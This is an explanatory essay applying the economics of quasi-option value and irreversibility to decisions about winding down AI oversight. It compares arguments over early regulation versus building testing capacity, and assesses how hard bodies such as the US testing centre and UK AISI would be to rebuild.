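# Quasi-option value and irreversibility in deciding whether to wind down AI oversight

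## What winding down AI oversight means, and why irreversibility changes the decision

Quasi-option value (QOV), a concept from environmental economics, is the gain from being able to use later information, given that one has postponed an irreversible act. Economists developed it in the 1970s for decisions about wild land, but the reasoning applies to any choice where one option rules out the others and better evidence is coming. Winding down AI oversight can be such a choice.

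Suppose advisers tell a government official that AI progress has slowed. The official's department funds a body that tests the most capable AI systems, largely because it expected those systems to keep improving fast. The official can close the body now and save the money, or keep it for some years to see whether the slowdown lasts. An analyst doing an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would weight the gains and losses in each possible future by their probability and recommend the option with the better average. But the options also differ in how easily they can be reversed. An official who keeps the body can still close it next year, while one who closes it may need years to get it working again if progress picks up. An AI company deciding whether to disband its own safety-testing team is in much the same position.

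The slowdown is still hypothetical, because AI capabilities have risen quickly through 2026, but officials need to know how to treat a claim that one has begun. A plateau, meaning a lasting end to rapid gains, looks like a temporary slowdown in its first months, and the official may have to decide before anyone can tell them apart. Governments and companies also cut oversight for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI, such as a tight budget or new leaders with other priorities. Those cuts can be just as hard to reverse, but waiting for evidence about AI progress will do little for an official whose problem is the budget.

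### Oversight capacity and restrictions

Oversight capacity is the staff, expertise, access to models, powers to obtain information and working relationships that let a body examine AI systems and act on what it finds. In practice, that means people who can build a test of whether a model helps users break into computer networks, an agreement with the developer to run the test before release, a right to see incident reports, and someone at the company who responds when the results look bad. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has this kind of capacity, as does the US government's centre for testing frontier models, which most people still know as CAISI although it changed its name in autumn 2026.

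Restrictions are binding limits on what AI developers may do, such as a rule that a model must pass a certain test before it goes on sale, or a ban on a particular use.

Capacity and restrictions can exist without each other. A testing body that works by voluntary agreement has capacity without restrictions, and a legislature can pass a strict rule even if nobody has the skill to check whether developers obey it. A legal duty to hand over test results is a borderline case. It binds developers, but it belongs with capacity because its purpose is to let someone examine the systems.

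Winding down can therefore mean cutting capacity, lifting restrictions, or both, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for the other. A developer's complaint that a pre-release rule delays its products is a reason to reconsider the rule, but not to dismiss the staff who examine the developer's models, since the cost of those staff is mostly salaries and computing time. Similarly, if models have stopped gaining dangerous abilities, a limit that lawmakers wrote with much stronger models in mind may be doing little good, and there may be a fair case for lifting it. Whether to dismiss the staff too is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on how long it would take to get them back.

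### The valley and the dam

The theory grew out of a debate in the early 1970s over whether to build more hydroelectric capacity in Hells Canyon on the Snake River. Economists had been writing about the costs and benefits of water projects since the 1930s, but had said almost nothing about the value of the landscapes these projects destroy. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) included that value and assumed that developed land could never become wild again. They found that it can be right to hold off on building even when today's benefits exceed today's costs, if the owner would soon want to undo the work.

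Removing a dam does not bring back the valley. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, describe how the land changes. Sediment settles out of the slowed water and fills part of the reservoir. The banks soak through and slide when the water level drops, as they did at the Brownlee Reservoir in the upper reaches of Hells Canyon. When the dam comes down decades later, the ground is different, so different plants and animals move in.

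The 1972 model treated development as irreversible but did not allow for new information. The three economists took future benefits as known. They assumed that the dam would be worth less each year as newer power plants made other electricity cheaper, and that the canyon would be worth more as more people wanted wilderness to visit. On those assumptions they concluded that the development "should be undertaken immediately, if at all". There was no reason to wait and see, because nothing new would be learned.

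Two years later Fisher and Kenneth Arrow added what the earlier model lacked, which was uncertainty about what a wild valley will turn out to be worth and the prospect of knowing more later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that, in certain important cases, uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs lowers its net benefit, which is a reason to hold the activity back. Henry, a French economist, reached a closely related result in the same year. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) called it the "irreversibility effect", a name still used for the finding that, under certain conditions, expecting to learn more is a reason to choose the more flexible option today. Henry published theory through the 1970s and also wrote detailed case studies of how governments made environmental decisions (Linnemer, 2026,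 *Man of Merit*).

An invented example shows how the ordinary calculation goes wrong. Suppose a dam would be worth 100 to a country. The valley, left alone, will turn out to be worth either 40 or 140, with equal odds, so its average worth is 90. In ten years, botanists and geologists will know which value is right. An analyst who uses the average will recommend building now, since 100 beats 90. But if the country waits, it can build the dam and get 100 if the valley is worth 40, or leave the valley alone and get 140 if it is worth that much. Those two results average 120, which is better than building today. Waiting also has a downside, mainly the electricity the country goes without in the meantime, and if the delay loses it more than 20 on average, it should build at once.

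The analyst's mistake was to use an average at a point where a better-informed person would be making a choice. The botanists' findings are useful only if the country still has the valley. Once the dam is up, they cannot change anything, so the value of building is the same whether or not they arrive. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, points out that waiting can never do worse than committing to preserve the valley for good, because a country that has waited can always go on preserving it. An analyst who ignores future information therefore undervalues leaving the valley alone, or at best gets it right, and will recommend building in some cases where waiting is better. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that replacing the unknown with its average may seem irrational,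 but adds that this has not stopped "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author".

The argument holds even if the decision-maker isn't cautious. The country in the example would swap a certain 100 for a coin toss that paid 100 on average. It waits because waiting has the higher average payoff. People who want to keep an AI oversight body often argue from caution, and people who want to close it reply that the caution is excessive. But even an official who isn't cautious could have a reason to keep the body open.

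Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimated how much the effect is worth in the case of a wild perennial relative of corn, which a deliberate search had found in a remote mountain range in Mexico. Farmers replant ordinary corn every year, so a perennial hybrid could save them a great deal, but that possibility would have been lost if someone had already cleared the land for a modern crop. Using partly hypothetical numbers, they put the average future benefit of developing the land at about $3.1 billion, against $0.76 billion for preserving it, and valued the prospect of learning more at about $0.33 billion. On those figures, development should wait unless its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $0.33 billion. An analyst who ignored the prospect of learning would develop if the immediate benefits were greater by any amount.

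There are few field estimates of quasi-option value. The OECD chapter cites work on Costa Rican forests which found that uncertainty justifies keeping more forest, but that this effect mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. The theory shows that a standard cost-benefit calculation omits this value, but an official should expect to have to work out whether it is large enough to change the answer in a given case.

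### When the argument holds

The argument needs uncertainty, irreversibility and the prospect of learning, and it lapses if any of them is missing.

An official who knew for certain that AI had reached a plateau that made oversight pointless should close the oversight body today, because there would be nothing left to find out. If closing were fully reversible, so that the same experts could return within a week with the same access to models, there would be no harm in closing now and reopening when the news changed. If people will know no more about AI progress in five years than they do today, waiting only postpones the same guess and costs five years of budgets. Fisher notes that learning and delay depend closely on each other. Being able to postpone the decision is valuable only because the decision-maker will learn something in the meantime, and that information is valuable only because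 they can still act on it.

Irreversibility comes in degrees. A cleared forest may grow back as a passable imitation of the original, and the OECD treats the sharp line between reversible and irreversible as a useful simplification. Fisher and Krutilla add that the argument also applies when restoration is possible but would cost too much or take too long. Their clearest illustration is Yellowstone, whose geysers could either attract visitors or supply steam to power stations. Congress can repeal the law that protects the park at any time, but nobody could make Old Faithful erupt again if engineers drew off hot water until the pressure dropped.

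Governments can set up new oversight bodies, so closing one is less final than losing a geyser. A closer comparison is with crafts that die out, which the same two economists mention in passing. One workshop closing is a private misfortune, but when the last people who know the craft are gone, society suffers a larger loss, because the knowledge needed to start again goes with them. Some of what an AI testing body has is like the workshop's tools, which a successor can buy, but some is closer to the knowledge that disappears with the people who hold it.

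According to the OECD, some economists hold that uncertainty and learning matter most and that irreversibility has limited importance, although most of the literature still assumes irreversibility.

Fisher and Hanemann also assume that what people learn does not depend on whether they develop the land. Botanists learn about wild corn by studying it, and clearing the tract would teach them nothing about its value. The proof also covers only a choice between developing everything and developing nothing. Neither assumption fully fits AI oversight. Much of the evidence about AI progress will arrive whatever the official does, because companies will keep releasing models and outsiders will keep measuring them. But some of it comes from the oversight body's own tests, which would end if the body closed. An official can also shrink the body by half, an option the proof does not cover.

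### Two other kinds of option value

Economists use "option value" for several different things, and the oldest has little to do with learning. Reiling and Anderson's *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* traces it to a 1964 article by Burton Weisbrod. Someone who may or may not visit a park in future might pay a little more than the visit is worth to them on average, to be sure that the park will be there. This older option value is the extra amount that risk-averse users pay to avoid the risk of losing the park. It does not involve time or new information, and economists have since shown that it can be negative. Arrow and Fisher called their own concept "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from the older one. Quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion and cannot be negative.

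For AI oversight, the older concept would describe what a nervous public might pay for the assurance that competent testers exist if needed. QOV describes what the official gains by deciding later, with better evidence. The public's premium may be a valid consideration, but it is a separate argument and should not be counted as QOV. The OECD chapter quotes a standard textbook that calls QOV "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures", and an analyst who has already compared acting now with waiting and then choosing does not need to add it as a separate benefit.

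Financial economists studying business investment developed a similar idea, called real options. In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck published a book about firms that face a cost they cannot recover, such as building a factory that can make only one product, when the future price of that product is unknown. Such a firm holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should count the value of the lost option as part of the factory's cost.

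Fisher argued that the theories of quasi-option value (QOV) and Dixit-Pindyck option value are formally equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, later showed that they are closely related but measure different things. QOV is the value of learning, given that the decision-maker has waited. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the net value of waiting, after subtracting what the decision-maker gives up by not acting now. An official can therefore find a positive QOV and still be right to close the oversight body today, if the drawbacks of keeping it open for another few years outweigh the value of the evidence.

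## Identifying the irreversible choice: making rules or closing capacity

In the Hells Canyon case, everyone agreed that damming the valley was the irreversible act, since a dam could be built later but not undone. Writers on AI policy disagree about which act is irreversible, and they draw opposite advice from the same theory. Some tell governments to hold off on AI rules, and others tell them to spend heavily on oversight now. An official who is thinking of winding down oversight has to identify the irreversible act before calculating anything. Quasi-option value (QOV) is a reason to postpone that act, so choosing the wrong one will lead to the wrong advice.

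### The argument against early rules

In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that in a young market it is often better to wait and see where problems arise. He thinks a government that changes its rules for every new invention risks getting them wrong. He is responding to the "pacing problem", the gap that opens when technology changes quickly and law slowly. Most people who worry about this gap want legislators to move faster.

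Rinehart uses the theory of real options to argue that a regulator has the same kind of option as a firm that has yet to build its factory. It can write a rule now or keep its authority in reserve until it knows more. The full value of a new rule therefore depends on its effect on future flexibility as well as its immediate costs and benefits, and a rule with modest benefits may not be worth giving up the option to wait.

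Rinehart thinks waiting isn't reckless because many existing rules already cover AI. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents, and also points to court cases on algorithmic discrimination, consumer protection law and the power to recall products. He argues that a new statute is only one way to govern, and often the least efficient one in a fast-moving industry. He accepts that while regulators keep their options open, companies that use AI face legal uncertainty, which is why some of them ask for regulation. But he thinks that badly conceived state laws, passed in a hurry to give companies certainty, could leave everyone worse off.

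A rule uses up the regulator's option only if the rule is hard to reverse. If a legislature could repeal a bad rule within a week, without expense or harm to anyone, it would lose nothing by trying one. Rinehart offers no evidence that rules are hard to reverse.

Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to do more, but in *Radical Optionality* they warn that regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". They also cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it, as a sign of how badly governments predict technology. Their clearest case of a rule that would have been slow to correct is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese startup DeepSeek had released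 a leading model whose base version apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. Had the bill become law, correcting the threshold would have taken a new bill and many months, if legislators managed it at all. A mistaken federal statute would be even harder to correct, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that regulation tends to accumulate over the long run, and that its greatest harm may be the products it keeps from ever appearing. Repealing the rules would not recover the years in which companies might have developed those products.

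Compliance costs are also partly sunk, meaning that a company cannot recover them if the government later drops the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs a company 3 to prepare for and 1 in each year that it applies. Repealing the rule saves the yearly 1 but does not return the 3. Before the rule passes, the 3 is therefore a good reason to wait until legislators are surer that they need the rule. Once the company has spent the 3, only the yearly 1 is a reason to repeal, of these two costs. Repeal could even waste the 3, if the government later reinstates the rule and companies have to rebuild what they dismantled.

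### The argument for building capacity early

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, rest their strategy of "radical optionality" on four assumptions. The first is a real possibility that developers will build "transformative" AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The second is that it is deeply uncertain what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and how best to respond. The third is that a technology this powerful, with both military and civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so a government cannot wait until the systems exist to start.

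They conclude that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while they build the ability to regulate competently, in case regulation becomes clearly necessary. Building that ability means hiring technical experts, testing models, requiring companies to report on their most advanced systems, protecting whistleblowers, setting up secure channels for sharing information and helping AI companies guard against theft.

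Much of the argument depends on the fourth assumption. Recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and drafting lawful but flexible powers all take time. A government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately, and may regulate harshly and badly instead. Winter and Bullock assert these lead times without measuring them, but they note that both the EU and the US are struggling to fill AI posts, partly because private employers can pay many times a government salary.

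Lead times also weaken Rinehart's analogy with finance. Someone who holds an option on a share can use it the same day, but a government needs people who understand advanced AI models, and an agreement or legal power that lets them inspect those models, before it can regulate them. If it has neither, its option to regulate later is worth much less than it appears.

Winter and Bullock go much further than most advocates of capacity. They argue that governments should be willing to spend an "almost unlimited" amount on keeping their options open, since even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be worth it if the other 5% improved the outcome of the most important invention in history. This follows from the stakes in their first assumption, and an official who believes that AI progress has slowed will be less confident in that assumption. Winter and Bullock accept that their policies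 would be mostly redundant if progress plateaus and it becomes clear that transformative systems are not on the horizon, but this won't be clear in the early months of a slowdown.

In a shorter restatement of the case, Bullock (2026) does not try to persuade readers who are certain that such systems will not arrive in their lifetimes. For everyone else, he thinks even a small chance is enough. That can be true only if keeping the option open imposes little burden, so his argument depends heavily on how much these policies burden companies.

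### Testing the claim of a negligible burden

In the essay, Winter and Bullock describe both the burden on AI companies and the effect on innovation as negligible. *Radical Optionality* (2026), LawAI's announcement of the essay, uses the more cautious phrase "without imposing significant costs on innovation".

Their best example is a reporting rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, proposed under President Biden. Companies building the most advanced systems would have reported the results of their internal safety tests and how they protected their model weights (the files that make up a trained model). According to Winter and Bullock, this would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. None of these companies objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report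 and how often, and stressed that the government must handle the information securely.

The email takes little effort to send, but someone has to prepare its contents. Rinehart tried to estimate that work in AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at companies subject to the BIS rule or to new California privacy provisions, and to estimate the hours needed in the first year and afterwards. His accounts of the result differ. In the version on the forum LessWrong, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S*, the models consistently predicted much higher costs than the official figures. In AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, he recalls that they often came close to those figures but expected higher ongoing costs. Rinehart calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable", and chatbots' guesses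 are not much more reliable. The test gives some reason to suspect that officials underestimate the ongoing cost of reporting, but it does not provide a figure that an analyst could use.

The burden also depends on what a company must report. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require the largest developers to publish safety plans like those they already published voluntarily, so the extra work should be small. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a detailed safety framework and a separate report on how each model complies with it. Winter and Bullock describe audits as "not quite as light-touch" as reporting, but call the burden fairly minimal if the rules are well designed. They concede that badly designed reporting duties could become onerous too.

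Company size probably matters most. In AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart estimated that AB 1018, a California bill with a very broad definition of automated systems, would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. He again used language models, and their estimates varied widely. For a developer whose model cost $100 million to train, the SB 1047 threshold, even the upper figure would be only 6% of that training cost. The same cost could cripple a small business that uses ordinary software.

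The claim that the burden is negligible is plausible for narrow reporting duties on a handful of very large developers, less certain for audits, and wrong for broad laws that reach ordinary businesses. Winter and Bullock don't propose such broad laws, but a legislature that likes their argument might still pass one.

### How easily governments have changed AI rules

In 2026 legislators changed two of the best-known AI laws before the main duties of either applied. This suggests that AI rules are easier to change than Rinehart's argument needs them to be.

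Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI systems in May 2024. Legislators later moved its start from February to June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Then Elon Musk's company xAI sued, the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, and on April 27 a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement (McDermott, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*). State lawmakers introduced a narrower replacement four days later, and the governor signed it on May 14. The original act will never take effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026). The replacement, due to start in January 2027, still requires companies to tell consumers about automated decisions and to keep records.

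The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems instead of replacing them. The AI Act's duties for these systems, including risk management, quality control and checks before sale, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves that date to December 2, 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as some biometric systems, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. Legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They did not conclude that the duties were mistaken. The change took about eight months. The European Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, according to a procedural note from the Council of the EU (2026), and it came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline.

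Both cases are evidence against the idea that an AI rule is permanent once passed. But neither shows what happens after companies have spent years complying with a rule and officials have built careers on enforcing it, when it would probably be harder to remove. Companies that prepared early for the 2026 European deadline also spent some money unnecessarily, or at least much sooner than they had to.

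The European postponement also has an effect that later legislators will find awkward to undo. A high-risk system lawfully on the market before the new date can stay there without meeting the new duties, and its maker can keep selling units of the same model, as long as the design does not change significantly. Each month of delay therefore adds to the stock of exempt systems. Postponing a restriction is usually easy to reverse on paper, but here the products sold in the meantime keep their exemption.

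The same regulation that eased restrictions also strengthened the EU's oversight capacity. It gave the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, wider authority over systems built on those models, with powers to request information, inspect premises and impose fines. It also called on the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, though that depends on the EU's budget process.

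### Why a ban on state rules can be hard to reverse

A draft of the US Congress's summer 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. Its sponsors later shortened the moratorium to five years, exempted some laws, and applied it only to states that accepted certain federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

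A moratorium on state AI laws would keep premature rules from piling up, but it would also be hard to undo. Winter and Bullock argue that because a moratorium is itself a federal statute, the difficulty of passing federal statutes would protect it from repeal just as it would protect a bad regulation. Congress would be unlikely to reverse a broad ban or to follow it soon with federal AI rules, so the country could go years with no government able to respond to a new problem. If Congress waits, it can still override state laws later, once it knows which are harmful or has a federal standard to replace them. Rinehart's own reasoning, that a government should keep its flexibility until it knows what needs regulating, also supports waiting.

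Waiting also has drawbacks here. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state requirements weigh most on small businesses and could lead some services to leave difficult states (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It also estimated that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, almost all of it extra tax revenue that the association assumes would come from faster AI adoption. Winter and Bullock call the problem of conflicting state laws almost purely hypothetical, but they mean laws on developing the most advanced models, which were few when they wrote. The CCIA's count includes AI laws of every kind.

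Since the Senate vote, the federal government has tried to limit state laws in ways that are easier to undo. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. A later president can revoke such an order. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the BIS reporting rule lapsed afterwards.

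*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal that would write existing federal AI programmes into law and override state laws for three years. A time limit makes a ban on state laws easier to reverse, because the ban ends if Congress does nothing. The limit does not help a state that needs to act in the second year. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the panel that Keith covered, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." By November 2026 Lori Trahan, the proposal's Democratic co-author, had rewritten the clause so that state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet signed on to the changes.

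### What changes once capacity and restrictions are separate

Rinehart writes about whether to pass AI bills, and he wants to protect the option to impose restrictions. Winter and Bullock want to protect the ability to use that option well. A government can do both by holding back on new limits while keeping the staff, access and information it would need to set good ones later. Rinehart leaves room for this when he writes that, for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention", since a government cannot detect much without people who can test the systems.

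Rinehart's argument gives an official no reason to close a testing body. A body that tests models by voluntary agreement imposes no rule that could turn out to be premature, and closing it would make the regulator's option harder to use. His argument does support caution about adding restrictions during a slowdown. The case for lifting an existing restriction is less clear-cut, because it depends on how long the legislature would take to put it back. The 2023 figures suggest that could be a very long time in Washington.

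The two sides still disagree about how much existing law can do while a government waits. Rinehart's list of federal documents and legal powers is long, but much of it concerns discrimination and unsafe products. Winter and Bullock cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They argue that releasing a model like that to the public without warning would probably have been legal and could have done serious harm. If they are right, existing law has a gap that waiting for court cases does not fill.

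They also disagree about reporting duties. A duty to hand over test results counts as capacity, and for the largest developers the cost seems low enough to justify keeping it through a slowdown. Rinehart would say that advocates of such duties have underestimated the cost before. Officials could ask companies for better data on the hours they spend complying, which could settle much of this disagreement.

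Audits are harder to classify. Winter and Bullock want auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety plan and whether the plan is adequate. The first check gathers information. The second depends on someone's standard of what is good enough, and the audit becomes a restriction if a company must meet that standard before it can release a model. An official reviewing an audit requirement may have good reason to keep the first check even while dropping the second.

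Both sides would prefer the federal government to deal with the gravest risks, but they disagree about state laws in the meantime. Rinehart considers hurried state laws a poor way to handle speculative dangers. Winter and Bullock see them as a second-best option that Congress should not remove until it has a replacement. So far, state laws seem easier to reverse than a federal ban on them, since Colorado replaced its own law within two years and a ban would need an act of Congress to undo. But the Cato paper notes that companies often build their products to suit the largest state, so a mistaken Californian rule could impose sunk costs on firms across the country before anyone repealed it.

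## Rating how hard each part of AI oversight would be to restore

If an official closes an oversight body, some parts of it would take much longer to restore than others. A finance ministry can restore the budget with one decision, but by then the staff will have found other jobs, and companies will have released models that nobody in government tested. Quasi-option value (QOV) depends on how irreversible the closure is, so the official needs to rate each part of oversight before calculating QOV.

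### The procedure

The official should start by listing the parts separately. For most oversight bodies, these will be technical staff, testing agreements with developers, secure facilities, reporting duties, legal powers and published data series. The list should also include companies' own safety teams and public commitments, because a government that closes its own body will rely on them more.

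For each part, the official then estimates how much it would cost to restore, how long it would take to get working again after the decision to restore it, and what the government could not get back at any price. The restoration cost excludes the yearly running cost, because the government saves that while the body is closed.

Some of the work of rebuilding can overlap, so the total time may be shorter than the sum of its parts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a legislature takes six months to approve funding, hiring then takes eight, negotiating access to models takes five and runs alongside the hiring, and the first round of tests takes another three. The body would be working again after 17 months. Faster negotiations would not shorten this, because hiring takes longer, but halving the hiring time would cut the total to 14 months, with negotiations then the slower step. It is therefore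 worth finding out which part holds up the others.

A rough scale is enough for the rating. A part is "easy" to restore if it would be back within about three months at little cost, "moderate" if it would be back within a year, and "hard" if it would take longer or if something important would be gone for good. These cutoffs are a matter of judgement. A part should stay unrated if there is no evidence of how hard it would be to restore, because an official who guesses will tend to favour whatever they already want to do.

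### The record of the US testing centre

The US government's testing centre is a useful case because it is still open, but several of its parts have weakened. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said dropping "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

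The centre's job changed less than its name. NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats that sentence almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Changing a name is easy to undo, and in this case it did not stop the testing.

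The centre's budget has hardly changed either. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

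Its leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns used to work. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on July 20, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, who had joined the agency only in June, became acting director. The Commerce Department promised a new director "in the coming weeks", according to Quartz (2026). Almost sixteen weeks later, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that there was still no permanent director and that some staff had left, but did not say how many.

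The centre's position within government is changing too. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information relayed by Reuters (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were now supposed to report informally to a White House office. Some people in the field think this could bring the centre more money and prominence, while others fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings. If the critics are right, the centre's reputation for independence would be harder to restore than its formal position in government.

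The record is most confusing on publication. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal, that in June 2026 administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put a new executive order into effect. The Associated Press later wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too sweeping, since NIST lists several later publications, including assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and guidance on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI systems. All the single-model assessments listed since the centre was renamed in 2025 are of Chinese models. The list has no recent American equivalent of the joint pre-release tests that the centre published with the UK under its original name.

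Even the centre's assessments of Chinese models have become narrower. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cites reports that the centre no longer publishes findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, it was supposed to study both and publish the results where appropriate.

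Republicans have objected as well. In a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asks the White House to let the centre publish again as far as possible. Budd points out that outside researchers build on its findings, and that its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Publication could resume at any time, but the warning would come too late for a business that had chosen a flawed model during the gap.

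The budget alone would not have shown any of these changes. Officials can wind down oversight capacity unintentionally by leaving a post empty or telling staff to keep their results private, so an official rating an oversight body should check whether each part still works.

### Bills to make the centre permanent

Members of both parties want to write the centre into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a hearing that it is "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". A committee unanimously approved his bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

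Obernolte thinks $20 million is too little. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needs. According to Transformer, a House rule also barred lawmakers from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling. An official will struggle to estimate the cost of rebuilding the centre if even its strongest supporters in Congress cannot say how much money it needs to run.

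Senators introduced a similar bill in February 2026, and an earlier version passed a committee in 2024, MeriTalk reported. As of late November 2026, there were no reports that either bill had become law.

If the centre were written into law, a later administration could not abolish it outright without Congress, though its staff could still resign and a director could still leave. Transformer suggests that the added stability could also attract better staff.

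### How long it took to build a testing body

Two governments have built bodies of this kind from almost nothing, and their timelines are the best available evidence on how long rebuilding would take. The dates for the American institute come from EA Crux Project, an unsigned wiki and so a weak source. The Biden administration announced the institute in October 2023, and it signed its first formal agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, about ten months later, on August 29, 2024. Its first published test, done jointly with the UK on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, appeared that November, about thirteen months after the announcement.

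The United Kingdom had far more money and strong political support. In April 2023, the British government announced an initial £100 million for an expert taskforce on AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was later renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute published its first test results, on five models, in May 2024, when it had just over 30 technical staff.

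The UK therefore also took about thirteen months, counting from the taskforce. Counting from the institute gives six, but leaves out the months the taskforce had already spent recruiting. Neither figure is exact, because a body can test models privately before it publishes anything, and the £100 million was never only for testing. Still, the two cases suggest that a government that badly wants this capacity should expect to wait about a year for its first published results.

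Extra money seems to have given the UK a larger institute more than an earlier start. Transformer reports that UK AISI now has almost six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press reports eight times the funding. The figures are compatible if Transformer counted the American loan and the Associated Press did not, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Transformer notes that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre.

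Particular tools can take longer than a year. In February 2025 the US centre announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems. The partnership's first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, came out twenty months later, on October 28, 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The questions measure how much a model helps people with chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Twenty months probably overestimates the work involved, because nobody has said when it began and the centre changed its name twice in that time.

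A government rebuilding a closed body would have some advantages over one starting from nothing. NIST's published guidance on the statistics of testing language models and on monitoring models after release would survive a closure. DualChem would also remain useful as long as Scale kept the questions secret, because a model that has seen a test in training can score well without having the skill. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says the results are trustworthy because the data is held back.

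It would also face two problems that the founders did not. Some former staff would not want to return to an employer that had dismissed them. The rest would be hardest to hire when they were most needed, because if AI progress picked up after a lull, companies would be recruiting the same specialists at much higher pay. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has told Congress that he hopes to bring testers in for limited "tours of duty". These could work well at a functioning body, where each group trains the next, but after a closure new testers would have nobody to learn from.

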